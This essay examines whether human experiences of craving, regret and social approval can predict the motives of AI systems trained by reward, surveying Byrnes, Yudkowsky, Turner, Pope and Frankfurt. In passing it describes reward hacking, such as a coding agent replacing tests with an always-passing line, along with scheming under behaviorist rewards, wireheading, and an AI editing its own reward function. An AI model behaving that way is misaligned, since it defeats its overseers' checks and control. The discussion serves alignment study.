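# Using human social intuitions to predict AI motivations

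## Human urges, AI motives and the dispute over comparing them

People often try to predict what an artificial intelligence will do by asking what a person would do in its place. They draw on their own experience of craving, pride, shame and temptation, and can easily do this without noticing because the result feels like common sense. Researchers in AI safety, who work to keep AI systems from causing harm, disagree about when this approach is sound.

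A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish that she did not want one. If a pill would remove the craving for good, she would take it. Her wish is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. An AI system that has come to seek reward, the score its designers use to shape its behavior, might not wish to be rid of its reward-seeking in the same way, even if it were clever enough to reflect on it. The expectation that it would may rest on a fact about smokers rather than on anything true of minds in general.

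Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has stated the problem most explicitly, in writings from 2025 and 2026, raised this worry in *Self-dialogue* (2025), where he argues both sides of a question about AI motives. One voice objects that the other has treated the urge to smoke as unwelcome, which is true for unhappy smokers, but that there is no reason to assume this in general. The other voice denies having done so.

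### Urges a person owns and urges a person disowns

Psychiatrists call an urge or thought ego-dystonic if it conflicts with how a person sees, or wants to see, themselves. They call a desire ego-syntonic if the person endorses it as their own. The unhappy smoker's craving is ego-dystonic, while a man who loves his pipe and thinks it suits him has an ego-syntonic craving for the same drug.

The term "ego-syntonic" goes back to Freud's *On Narcissism* (1914), in a discussion of how love raises and lowers self-regard. Freud divided erotic attachments into those that are ego-syntonic and those that have "suffered repression". The opposite of an ego-syntonic wish in that passage is therefore a repressed one, which may never become conscious. In modern usage, the opposite can be a conscious wish, such as the smoker's desire for a cigarette.

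Freud also had a theory of why one man indulges an impulse that another rejects with indignation. In *On Narcissism*, he argued that the second man has set up an ideal inside himself and measures himself against it; merely knowing society's standards would not be enough. Freud traced this ideal to criticism from parents, then teachers, and finally public opinion, and he thought guilt began as a fear of losing the parents' love. If the smoker, like other people, disowns urges by a standard taken from others, then a mind without any such standard has no basis for disowning an urge. This inference doesn't depend on the rest of Freud's theory of libido.

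Clinicians now use the two words mainly to tell disorders apart. *Obsessionality & compulsivity*, a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) from the patient's side, defines egodystonia as a behavior, desire, dream, impulse or thought that people do not recognize as their own or that conflicts with their self-image. According to the study, an ego-dystonic thought need not be false, because a self-image is partly imaginary. If two people each spend an hour every evening straightening their desks, one may have OCD and the other obsessive-compulsive personality disorder (OCPD), a lasting pattern of rigidity and perfectionism. The person with OCD typically finds the thoughts behind the straightening intrusive and fights them, while the person with OCPD believes that desks ought to be straight. *Overvalued Ideas*, a 2026 review, reports that people with OCPD seldom experience their beliefs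 as unwelcome, and that their distress comes more often from quarrels with others or from practical consequences. The same person can have both conditions. *The impact of obsessive-compulsive personality disorder on obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2025) estimates that 15 to 36 percent of OCD patients also have OCPD. The label therefore applies to a particular thought or urge, and an observer who saw only the straightened desk could not tell which label to use.

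### How training gives a system something like motives

The AI side of the comparison uses terms from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the "agent") acts, receives a number, and adjusts itself to receive higher numbers later. The reward function is the rule that sets this number. For example, in teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, an agent on a small grid receives −0.04 for each step and +1 or −1 for reaching a final square.

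Reward covers only the present moment, and an agent that considered nothing else would play badly. The *value* of a square is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from there on. A square two steps from the good exit gives the same −0.04 reward as any ordinary square, but its value is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 if nothing goes wrong. The agent does not know these totals in advance, so it learns a value function, which estimates how good a situation or plan is and guides the agent's choices.

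The two functions can disagree, and Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates this with drugs. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would produce plenty of reward in the brain, but they refuse because the learned estimate rates the plan as bad before any reward arrives. Some people go further and in effect edit their own reward function, such as alcoholics who take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

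In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes uses "desire" for whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another, so both "I can't resist another cigarette" and "I want to get out of debt" count. By this definition, someone who exercises without wanting to has found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance. The definition doesn't initially distinguish desires a person endorses from those they don't, and neither does the mathematics of reward.

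A value function comes to favor one thing over another through credit assignment, the process that attributes a reward to something that came before it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty as associating actions with their long-term consequences. In *Self-dialogue*, Byrnes gives the example of his urge to pull out his phone and see whether anyone has liked his jokes. Usually nobody has, but the urge persists because checking has come just before a reward often enough to get some of the credit.

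Credit can also be assigned to the reward itself. Wireheading means seeking the reward signal, or its direct trigger, instead of what the reward was meant to encourage, as when a robot seizes the button its trainer presses to reward it. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is a desire for more reward other things equal, from a strong one, which is a desire for nothing but reward. He thinks almost all humans have only the weak drive. For example, a child learns that candy predicts a pleasant signal. Later she learns that certain events in her brain predict the same signal, but she does not come to crave them. On Byrnes's account, this is because the candy already predicts the reward, so there is no surprise to drive further learning.

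Wireheading is an extreme form of reward hacking, which is scoring well on a training or test measure in a way the measure's designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent hacks its reward if it replaces the tests its program must pass with a line that always reports success.

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behavior and the state of the world, never on the agent's thoughts. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he points out that under such a function a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. The trainer is in the same position as the observer with the straightened desk. Some rewards are not behaviorist. Some game-playing agents earn a bonus for curiosity, and people can get a reward just by thinking, as when someone realizes an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment.

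Byrnes mostly has in mind brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns and plans by methods similar to those of the human brain. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are trained differently. Developers first train the model, without reward, to predict human text, so that given "The capital of France is", it puts a high probability on "Paris". Byrnes observes that people imitate others because they want to, whereas the model produces what it predicts because that is how it works. Developers then use reinforcement learning. They may train a second model on examples of good and bad answers and use its scores as reward, or they may reward answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. The two stages produce a persona, the character a language model enacts, such as a helpful assistant. In mid-2025 Byrnes judged that most of the models' abilities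 still came from the prediction stage, and he left open whether that would last. The balance between the two stages matters for the smoker question because human text includes many people who regret their cravings.

### Where researchers disagree

Some researchers hold that humans are the best-known example of a mind whose motives were shaped by learning, and that it would be perverse to ignore them. Even Byrnes, who distrusts much reasoning from human experience, draws his clearest examples of learned motives from humans, arguing that the brain, too, runs reinforcement learning. He also treats human kindness as proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. The case for comparison looks stronger for AI that copies the brain, because human behavior is evidence about any mechanism the two share. *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* defends the comparison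 for AI that engineers would build by working out the brain's essential computations and reproducing them.

Others reply that evidence about humans is different from human intuition. Social instincts, such as the innate desire for approval, may have shaped our sense of what is natural for a mind, and an AI may lack those instincts. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes attributes this sense mainly to Approval Reward, his name for a hypothesized brain signal that rewards thoughts and actions that people we admire would approve of. He says few people can imagine its absence.

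Byrnes argues that wanting something usually helps an agent get it, so an agent that plans ahead and rates an outcome highly should also rate its own wanting of that outcome highly. By this logic, an AI that seeks reward would be content to keep seeking it. The smoker's inner conflict requires a second source of motivation that responds to the wanting itself, and Byrnes thinks that in humans this is mostly social approval. The claim about planning agents is fairly secure for an agent with one dominant aim and no reward for its thoughts. The claim about humans is much less secure, because Byrnes himself describes his neuroscience in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* as a set of hypotheses that still need experimental data.

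Researchers can also forecast AI motives with little reference to people. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* assesses each candidate motive by whether an AI that had it would cause training and deployment to favor that AI. For instance, a competent system that wanted paperclips in the long run would try to gain influence, because influence leads to paperclips. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require imagining being such a system.

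On a third view, the answer depends on how the AI is built. *6 reasons* distinguishes three cases. Language models copy humans and so show some of the behavior that Approval Reward produces in people, though researchers dispute whether it would survive as the models grow more powerful. Agents built around reinforcement learning would have none of this behavior unless programmers deliberately put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. An idealized utility maximizer, which picks whatever action best serves a fixed goal, could not have it under the usual assumptions. Byrnes declines to judge the case of language models because he does not expect them to lead to general AI, though many people will find it odd to set that case aside. One reader replied under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that the division is less clear than it looks, because developers now reward language models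 through written principles that another model interprets, which raises many of the same questions as a brain-like reward function. A commenter on *6 reasons* had a more basic doubt and thought the history of engineering complex systems was a better guide than any comparison with humans.

### What a wrong comparison costs

Careless comparison with humans can make forecasts of AI motives too hopeful. People sometimes think hard about a bad urge, side with their better desires and change their lives, so a forecaster may expect a reflective AI to do the same. Byrnes reports that a senior funder of AI safety work confidently told him that urges come from human nature while desires come from "reason". If that were true, a machine with more reason would have better desires. But if the desires people endorse come largely from social drives, an AI without those drives could reflect indefinitely and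 only get better at pursuing its existing aims.

It also would not clearly be good if an AI resisted temptation the way people resist drugs. Someone who refuses an addictive drug is protecting their present values from a change that their reward system would otherwise make. To its programmer, an AI that did the same would be overriding its own reward function, and perhaps editing it, which would make its eventual goals hard to predict.

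Drawing on human experience also leads to forecasts that are too pessimistic. The word "reward" suggests pleasure and then drugs, which misleads people into picturing the AI as an addict who will do anything for the next dose. But an agent can learn to value the things that came just before its rewards, such as finishing a task, without caring much about the reward signal. And a weak wireheading drive has to compete with other motives. Byrnes remarks that if a man tells you he likes to feel good, you do not conclude that he would throw you down an elevator shaft for a slightly comfier chair. An AI could still care about reward above all else, but calling it an addict is not evidence that it does.

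The literature contains no established protocol for sorting good comparisons from bad ones. It does contain the pieces of a check, each of them contested, and they fit together in this order:

1. Choose a starting assumption: that the AI resembles a human in the relevant respect until shown otherwise, or that it does not.
2. Find what produces the intuition in humans, whether a social drive, a general feature of learning or something else.
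3. Look for hidden social motives in the thought experiment, such as the shame that comes along unnoticed with a story about cigarettes.
4. Ask whether the AI has the same cause, first for an agent trained by reward and then for a language model trained on human text.
5. Turn the intuition into a prediction and test it on actual models.

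## Choosing a starting assumption: likeness or difference

Before anyone has studied how a particular AI system works, a forecaster has to assume either that it is like a person or that it is not. This assumption determines which side has to provide evidence and what the forecaster predicts if neither does. A forecaster who assumes likeness will expect a reward-seeking AI to have something like the smoker's regret until there is a good argument against it. One who assumes difference won't expect that regret but has no other prediction to replace it, because an AI that is unlike a human could have almost any motive.

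### The same choice in the study of animals

Psychologists have argued about the same choice with animals for more than a century. In the 1880s George Romanes collected stories of clever pets and often credited the animals with the reasoning a person would have used. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist, responded in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) with a rule now known as Morgan's canon: do not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate's latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn this by pushing his head between the railings at one place after another until he happened on the spot beneath the latch. A visitor who had not seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

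Morgan's canon forbids explaining an animal's behavior by a higher mental faculty, such as human-like thought, when a lower one, such as habit, would explain it. But there is no agreed ranking of faculties, and an explanation that uses only lower ones may need dozens of separate habits where a single act of understanding would do. A scientist who follows the canon strictly will seldom overestimate an animal's faculties but may often underestimate them. Morgan saw part of the problem, and in a later edition he allowed the higher explanation if there was independent evidence that the animal had the faculty.

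In a 1999 article, the primatologist Frans de Waal used the term "anthropodenial" for the refusal in advance to see traits that humans and other animals may share. His reasoning was evolutionary. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited one mechanism than that each evolved its own. A chimpanzee that kisses a rival after a fight is therefore probably doing something close to what a person would be doing. But the argument weakens as species become more distantly related, and AI systems share no evolutionary ancestry with humans. A charge of anthropodenial against AI skeptics would need to rest on some other link between AI and humans, such as training on human writing.

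In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warned that researchers who deny some ability to an animal often measure it against an idealized picture of people, a habit he called anthropofabulation. For example, an experimenter might deny that a chimpanzee knows what another chimpanzee wants because it only follows gaze and posture, but people also rely on gaze and posture much of the time. Buckner's remedy, which he took from Hume, is to apply the same explanation to humans and animals when they do the same thing. This rules out a double standard, though it doesn't establish which explanation of the human case is correct. The funder who told Byrnes that desires come from "reason" held a similarly idealized picture of people.

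### When a likeness supports a conclusion

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out an analogy as two columns. If the columns are sound and light, echoes are paired with reflections, loudness with brightness, and pitch with color. Each row pairs similar things, while the items within a column are causally related, as when a sound wave strikes a wall and produces an echo. Someone arguing by analogy takes something known in one column and infers its partner in the other. Hesse held that the similarities support this inference only if they are causally related to the thing inferred.

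Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) sets two requirements for an argument by analogy. The person making it must state how the shared features are connected with the inferred feature in the familiar case, and there must be no known difference that would break that connection in the new case. So if a machine shares twenty features with people, those features are evidence that it also has some other human trait only if some of them are involved in producing that trait.

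Byrnes's urge to check his phone is a fairly good analogy for the behavior of a game-playing agent, because the agent also learns by credit assignment, which is what produces the urge in Byrnes. One should therefore expect the agent to value steps that regularly came before its rewards, and to keep taking them for a while when they lead nowhere. The inference could still fail if the agent can tell in advance when the steps will lead nowhere, since it would soon stop taking them on those occasions.

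A chatbot's warm apology for a mistake gives no reason to think it will try not to repeat the mistake. People who apologize warmly usually feel guilty, and guilt also makes them try not to repeat the offense. The chatbot's apology shares the wording of theirs, but the wording doesn't produce that effort. A language model can produce the same words because they are a likely continuation of the conversation. It may still avoid the mistake next time, perhaps because its developers penalized that mistake in training.

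### Yudkowsky's warning

The best-known argument against predicting AI from human intuition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. His *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) describes the error as using your own brain as a black box. You ask yourself what would happen and trust the answer, even though the thing you are predicting works nothing like a brain.

Yudkowsky's example comes from biology. Some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would restrain their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. In another essay, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky describes how Michael J. Wade later created artificial conditions for selection between groups, repeatedly selecting insect populations for low numbers of adults. Instead of restraining their breeding, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

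Yudkowsky's explanation for why the biologists missed this is that a human brain looks for solutions to a shortage in an order set by human preferences. It goes straight to something like a one-child agreement and never considers breeding freely and then eating the neighbors' daughters. Natural selection does not search in that order. The biologists found reasons why restraint would make foxes fitter, rather than arguing openly that evolution would do what they would do. Yudkowsky thinks people do the same with AI. When told that a machine need not think as they do, they come up with a reason why any machine must.

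A reader objected that Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about humans, who have often enslaved their neighbors when facing shortages. Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed only that the cruel solution would not occur to his readers and did not occur to the biologists, not that no human would think of it. People who project humanity onto something usually project their own society. This is a problem for anyone who presumes likeness, because a forecaster who asks what a person would want tends to answer with what she and her friends would want.

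In another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky compared words to the control lever of an alien spaceship. If a thief pries off the lever that makes the ship vanish and bolts it to his own ship, it won't work, because the machinery it controlled is still in the alien ship. Similarly, a punch in the nose makes a person angry only because the person has machinery for anger. Yudkowsky left open the possibility that silicon could have the same machinery, but he wanted somebody to check that it was there.

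*Anthropomorphic Optimism* uses an extreme example, natural selection. Natural selection doesn't learn within a lifetime and has no model of the world, so the human brain is bad at predicting it. Some AI systems are much more like us than natural selection is. The paper also makes its warning conditional, saying that the brain's answer is worthless when the causal structure is too different to justify trusting it. That leaves open how different a particular AI is, so the warning supports a general presumption of difference less than readers sometimes think.

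### Humans as neglected evidence

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), argued in 2022 that their field had overcorrected. Researchers had spent years using idealized mathematical agents to study how to make an AI care about something in the outside world, such as diamonds. But some people do care about diamonds, so a real process must have caused this and an explanation of it must exist, whereas there is no such guarantee for a proposal about an imaginary agent.

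Turner and Pope wanted to know which rewards and which concepts, in what order, lead a person to value something, and then to ask which of these an AI would share. They explicitly did not want to treat people as a black box and reason that since people mostly turn out decent, a somewhat superhuman machine will too.

One reader replied that many researchers had already studied how people come to care about one another and concluded that the mechanisms would not carry over to AI. For instance, humans have roughly equal power, and they treat animals, which have much less, rather badly. Pope answered that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, and that until we know why some people do care about animals, we can't say whether the cause could work in a machine. This fairly answers someone who is sure the mechanisms won't transfer, but it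 gives no reason to think they will. Another reader doubted that psychology has a full mechanical explanation of anything. If that is right, we may not be able to use the evidence for a long time.

Turner and Pope are closer to Yudkowsky's 2008 position than their tone suggests. Neither side trusts an intuition about machines merely because it is vivid. They disagree on the factual question of how closely the way an AI forms values resembles the way a person does. Turner and Pope expected a close resemblance for the first general AI, and much of their case depends on it.

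### Evolution or a single lifetime

People who draw lessons about AI from humans still disagree about which human example to use. Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin* uses evolution. Natural selection favored those who left more descendants, yet it produced people who care about food, friends and music, and who use contraception. By analogy, training an AI hard on one objective need not produce an AI that pursues that objective.

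Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* argues for comparing the AI's reward function to the brain's reward system, and the AI's values to one person's values. Evolution shaped human values only indirectly, by adjusting genes that specified a brain, which then learned values from experience. AI training adjusts the network itself, which is more like what happens within a lifetime. There are also billions of people to study, but human evolution happened only once, and most of it is lost in prehistory. Pope thinks evolution could not have made early humans value genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept and selection can't favor a trait that nobody has.

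In weighing evidence about how training shapes values, Pope gave roughly 60 percent of the weight to human learning, 4 percent to evolution, and the rest to other sources, such as economics and existing machine-learning results. He later noted that his weights had shifted a good deal toward the machine-learning results. Turner's *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* makes a similar comparison, and adds that nearly every difference between brains and AI systems that weakens the analogy to human learning weakens the analogy to evolution more.

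A forecast of an AI's values depends partly on whether its training is compared to evolution or to a single human life. The comparison to evolution suggests that the AI's values may bear little relation to what its training favored. The relation seems imperfect but recognizable if the comparison is to a human life, since someone who grew up loving dogs rarely wants a future without them. Neither comparison suggests a strong wireheading drive. Pope notes that most people would refuse the greatest possible reward if it meant killing a member of their family.

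The lifetime comparison is weaker than Pope's count of billions suggests, because humanity may be closer to one case than to billions as a sample of what different reward functions produce. Pope allows that people differ somewhat in their reward circuitry, but they inherit it from a common stock, and nearly all of them grow up among other people. If Byrnes is right that a social reward underlies much of what people endorse in themselves, almost everyone in the sample has that reward. A reader of Turner's essay also objected that people get most of their values from society through language, and only partly from their reward circuitry. If so, a system that learns from text may resemble us for a reason that a comparison of reward systems leaves out.

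In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope disputes the claim that AI abilities will jump suddenly and outpace the methods that keep AI under control, as human abilities jumped once culture took off. He attributes the human jump to an oddity of evolution. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, and before culture, all of that learning was lost at death. If culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge would grow about 100,000 times faster than through evolution alone. AI developers do not discard billions of learning steps for each one they keep, so Pope sees no similar waste whose removal would make AI abilities jump.

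Quintin Pope concludes that if we understand why something happened, and the cause is absent in the new case, the old case is no evidence. His example is a carmaker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. The explosions are no evidence that other companies' cars will explode. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected to the example and asked readers to suppose that such a company had nonetheless come to dominate the market. Pope answered that he had designed the two cases to look alike but share no causes. His rule is sound, but it applies only when we understand the cause. People are seldom as sure about why human abilities increased so quickly as they would be about why a car with landmines for hubcaps exploded.

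Researchers disagree about whether evolution is an example of failed alignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts the huge growth of the human population as a success by evolution's own measure, and so draws the opposite lesson from the same history. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) would drop the analogy altogether. It grants that the analogy may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, but argues that we now have direct evidence of how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and that even poor evidence of this kind is better. Evolution does show, more modestly, that a process selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. A commenter observed that this point doesn't need evolution, since good performance in training doesn't tell you how the system achieves it. That seems right, and it also counts against relying too heavily on the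 lifetime comparison.

### Why people see minds in things

People do not choose a starting assumption from a neutral position. In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three things govern how readily people attribute human minds to animals, gadgets and gods. First, knowledge about people, and above all about oneself, comes to mind most easily, so we use it first and correct it later if we know enough about the thing in question. Second, people want to understand and predict what is around them, a motive the psychologists called effectance. Third, people want company. The theory therefore predicts that people will attribute human minds more readily to unpredictable machines, and that lonely people will do so more readily than others.

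*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on conversational systems, collects related explanations for anthropomorphism. One is that the tendency to see agents everywhere may have helped our ancestors survive, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is less dangerous than missing a real one. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched triangles and circles move about a screen described chases, fights and escapes. Language models trigger this tendency more strongly because, until recently, only people could hold a varied conversation. The review coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind that fluent text produces, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. This impression may persist even when people know they are talking to a program.

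It is harder to say how much people overestimate AI's likeness to humans. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies and found that researchers largely agree on the definition of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that isn't human, but measure it in quite different ways.

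These explanations depend very little on whether the machine has the motive in question. A lonely user and a contented one may form different views of the same chatbot, so the strength of a person's impression that an AI is proud or tempted is poor evidence that it is. Freire and colleagues note that an impression can come from an unreliable source and still be correct, and they recommend judging each attributed capacity separately. For motives, this means that evidence of planning in an AI shouldn't count as evidence of shame.

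### What speaks for each default

The presumption of likeness has gained defenders as AI systems have become more capable. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points to groups of AI agents in which some plan, others execute, and some argue or refuse to cooperate. He writes that someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software needs a new theory for each of these behaviors, while someone who thinks of it as broadly human-like can already explain them. Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, largely sides with a commentator called Roon, who thinks that picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people for the future better than the alternative. The blogger considers it a category error to call AI sentient, so he defends the picture only as a tool for prediction.

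Assuming that AIs have humanlike motivations is useful because it quickly gives a definite answer that can turn out to be wrong. But humans cooperate, refuse, obey and rebel, so explaining any of these behaviors afterward by pointing out that people do it too doesn't predict much. The assumption would earn credit if people could use it to predict beforehand which human behavior will appear and when.

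*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), a forum post, offers a more cautious defense. It points out that humans have many of the properties that worry people about advanced AI: they pursue goals, understand their situation, deceive, and are sometimes dangerous in proportion to their abilities. A public that pictured AI as something like a person might therefore be more alarmed, and rightly so. The post argues this only tentatively, and insists that anyone who uses the comparison must also stress that AI systems lack the innate mechanisms that keep most people kind. One reader feared that the comparison would instead make people less alarmed, since some already fall in love with their chatbots.

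The same author co-wrote *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, the 2017 defense of comparing brain-like AI with people. In a comment under his post, he says he no longer thinks this approach is adequate for aligning even a fairly human-like AI, because engineers probably won't manage to copy human social instincts, and because people who have those instincts still behave badly outside the social setting that keeps them in check. He still finds the comparison helpful for thinking about what such an AI would be like.

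In effect, he assumes in his post that an AI will share humans' dangerous traits but not their protective ones. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid disaster, since wrongly expecting kindness may do far more harm than wrongly expecting trouble. But although caution can justify preparing for an ambitious AI, it doesn't make the ambition any more likely.

The case for presuming difference is strongest when a comforting forecast depends on a human trait that nobody has found in the machine. But a forecaster who has decided to set human experience aside will still draw on human intuitions when she needs an answer, possibly without noticing. For example, the biologists who expected foxes to show restraint would probably not have agreed that they were treating evolution as a person.

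Both presumptions substitute for knowledge, so they matter less as we learn more. If a trait has a known cause in people and the AI has the same cause, with nothing to block it, then the trait is likely, whichever presumption we started with. If the AI lacks the cause, the human case is no longer a reason to expect the trait, although something else could still produce it. In the smoker's case, we need to find out what makes her wish the craving away.

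## Finding what produces the intuition in humans

Someone who wishes a craving away has both the craving and an objection to it. The craving is easier to explain, since ordinary reward learning produces cravings in rats. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers attribute the objection to quite different causes, and the correct explanation determines which other minds we should expect to have such objections.

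### Frankfurt's three addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described three people with the same addiction in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain from taking it. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on, so he fights the craving, but he fails. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to bring it back if it began to fade. The third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may also feel pulled both ways, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt thought that very young children and all non-human animals are wantons.

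Frankfurt distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to govern what one does, which he called a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition because he wants his desire to abstain to govern what he does. Frankfurt thought that having such volitions is what makes someone a person.

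Frankfurt used "wanton" for someone who never asks whether he would like to want something else. He allowed that a wanton might reason very well about how to get what he wants. So a forecaster who expects an intelligent mind to reject its urges is also assuming that it evaluates its own desires.

Frankfurt described the structure of the unwilling addict's desires but did not try to explain what causes it. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and that an addict could be a wanton about his second-order desires too. Watson proposed instead that the addict's values, his judgments about what is good, oppose the craving. This still leaves the question of where those values come from.

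### From a pleased friend to a wish about oneself

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes suggests that the cause is a small circuit deep in the brain that reacts to other people's feelings. If a friend is happy, the circuit gives you a little reward, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward and discusses in *Social drives 1*. Approval Reward comes from the same circuit in the special case where the friend is thinking about you. Say you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other, and she looks pleased. That feels good, so you learn to want Zoe to like you and what you are doing. If she looks annoyed, the reward is negative.

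The signal's strength depends on who Zoe is. Byrnes supposes that the brain keeps a running estimate of whether each person is a friend or an enemy, and that the signal also grows with arousal, the bodily alertness that important people provoke. So the signal is strongest for people we like and look up to. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. For enemies, the signs flip. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) calls the results Schadenfreude Reward, which makes us want to see enemies suffer, and Provocation Reward, which makes us want to pick fights.

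Next, the signal generalizes to people who aren't there. Byrnes thinks this happens inside the reward function itself, so merely picturing an admirer can trigger the signal. The imagined version is weaker than the real one, but it takes no effort and comes immediately. He wouldn't be surprised if some people turned their attention to it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He gives the example of his own urge to reread his blog posts after someone important to him has praised one. He eventually decided that he was picturing that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

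The last step connects this to desires about desires. Thinking of yourself as a person with a bad knee, unlike simply feeling the pain, involves a picture of yourself, and Byrnes thinks such pictures are closely tied to how you would look to somebody else. So these thoughts tend to feel good when you picture something your friends admire. Byrnes argues that the desires we call our own are more or less the ones we feel good picturing ourselves as having.

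Byrnes illustrates this with a man who likes reading in bed and also likes walking alone outdoors. If his friends admire outdoor types and think reading is embarrassing, he will say he skipped his walk because he is addicted to a dumb book. If they admire the well-read, he will say restlessness kept him from reading. He has the same two desires in both cases, and only changes which one he labels an urge. Byrnes expects the label to predict other things too, such as what the man uses willpower on and what he would change about himself with a drug or therapy. On this account, endorsed desires are roughly those that would impress the people we admire if they could read our minds, and the rest of the reward function mostly produces what we experience as urges.

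Byrnes's own framework shows why he needs the qualifier "mostly". *6 reasons* lists three ways in which wanting something can have consequences. You may act on the desire and get the thing, along with whatever comes with it. Other people may detect the desire. Or your own reward function may respond to the thought of having the desire, which is how Approval Reward is supposed to work. The first is enough to make a gambler wish she didn't love gambling, because that love leads to bets and she may lose her house, even if she has no audience, real or imagined. But it doesn't explain why she feels that gambling is the intruder and the house is what she really cares about, since for planning purposes each desire is an obstacle to the other.

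### What neuroscience supports

Some parts of Byrnes's account have good support. Neuroscientists widely accept that the brain learns from reward signals, and approval seems to act as a reward. In a 2008 brain-imaging study, Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato had people gamble for money and, separately, read what others supposedly thought of them. Good opinions and winnings activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a region involved in reward. Neuroscientists also know that small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus govern drives. One group is active when an animal is hungry and a neighboring group when it is full, and each inhibits the other. Byrnes models his friend-or-enemy estimate on this pair.

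But he has not identified any such neurons. In the comments under *Social drives 2*, he says that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet found the friend and enemy groups, which are probably among the hundreds of small neuron groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. He also says that two, three or seven circuits could equally well have produced the behavior he attributes to one. The claim that the brain rewards approval is therefore fairly secure, but the claim that a single circuit does this and also produces compassion and pride is a conjecture.

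Some independent evidence supports the imagined onlooker. In a 1979 review, Sidney Shrauger and Thomas Schoeneman found that people's views of themselves agree well with how they think others see them, and much less well with how others actually see them. One would expect this if imagined approval shapes the self-image, but also if people assume that everyone shares their opinion of themselves.

One reader pointed out that Approval Reward explains why Carol would be honest if her friends admire honesty, but not why she would punish a liar. Punishing liars wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign that someone values honesty, which leaves unexplained why anyone first punished them. Byrnes proposed a two-stage answer. First, people get angry at whoever makes their lives worse, as when a girl who wants pizza for dinner comes to resent her sister for lobbying for sushi. Everyone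 then learns that anger at an act is a sign of caring about it, so Carol can use anger to show her values to people she admires. The reader found this plausible, pending an account of how a friend becomes an enemy, which Byrnes says he hasn't worked out in detail.

Researchers on social norms disagree about how much of this people inherit. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* supports part of Byrnes's picture, arguing that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history and so helped to pass norms on. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the common view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialized for handling rules, and explains norms through cultural evolution instead. Byrnes can accept much of this, because his signal responds to Zoe's feelings and contains no rules. Westra and Andrews,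 in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list several other candidates, including shared intentionality (the capacity to do things together as a "we") and the minimizing of prediction errors.

### Reason, shards and modules

The oldest rival explanation, which the AI safety funder gave Byrnes, is that urges come from human nature and desires from reason. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain theorist, has an anatomical version in which urges come from the brainstem and desires from the neocortex, the brain's large folded outer layer. If he were right, an AI modeled on the neocortex alone would have desires but no urges, which is partly why Hawkins dismisses the risk of extinction from AI.

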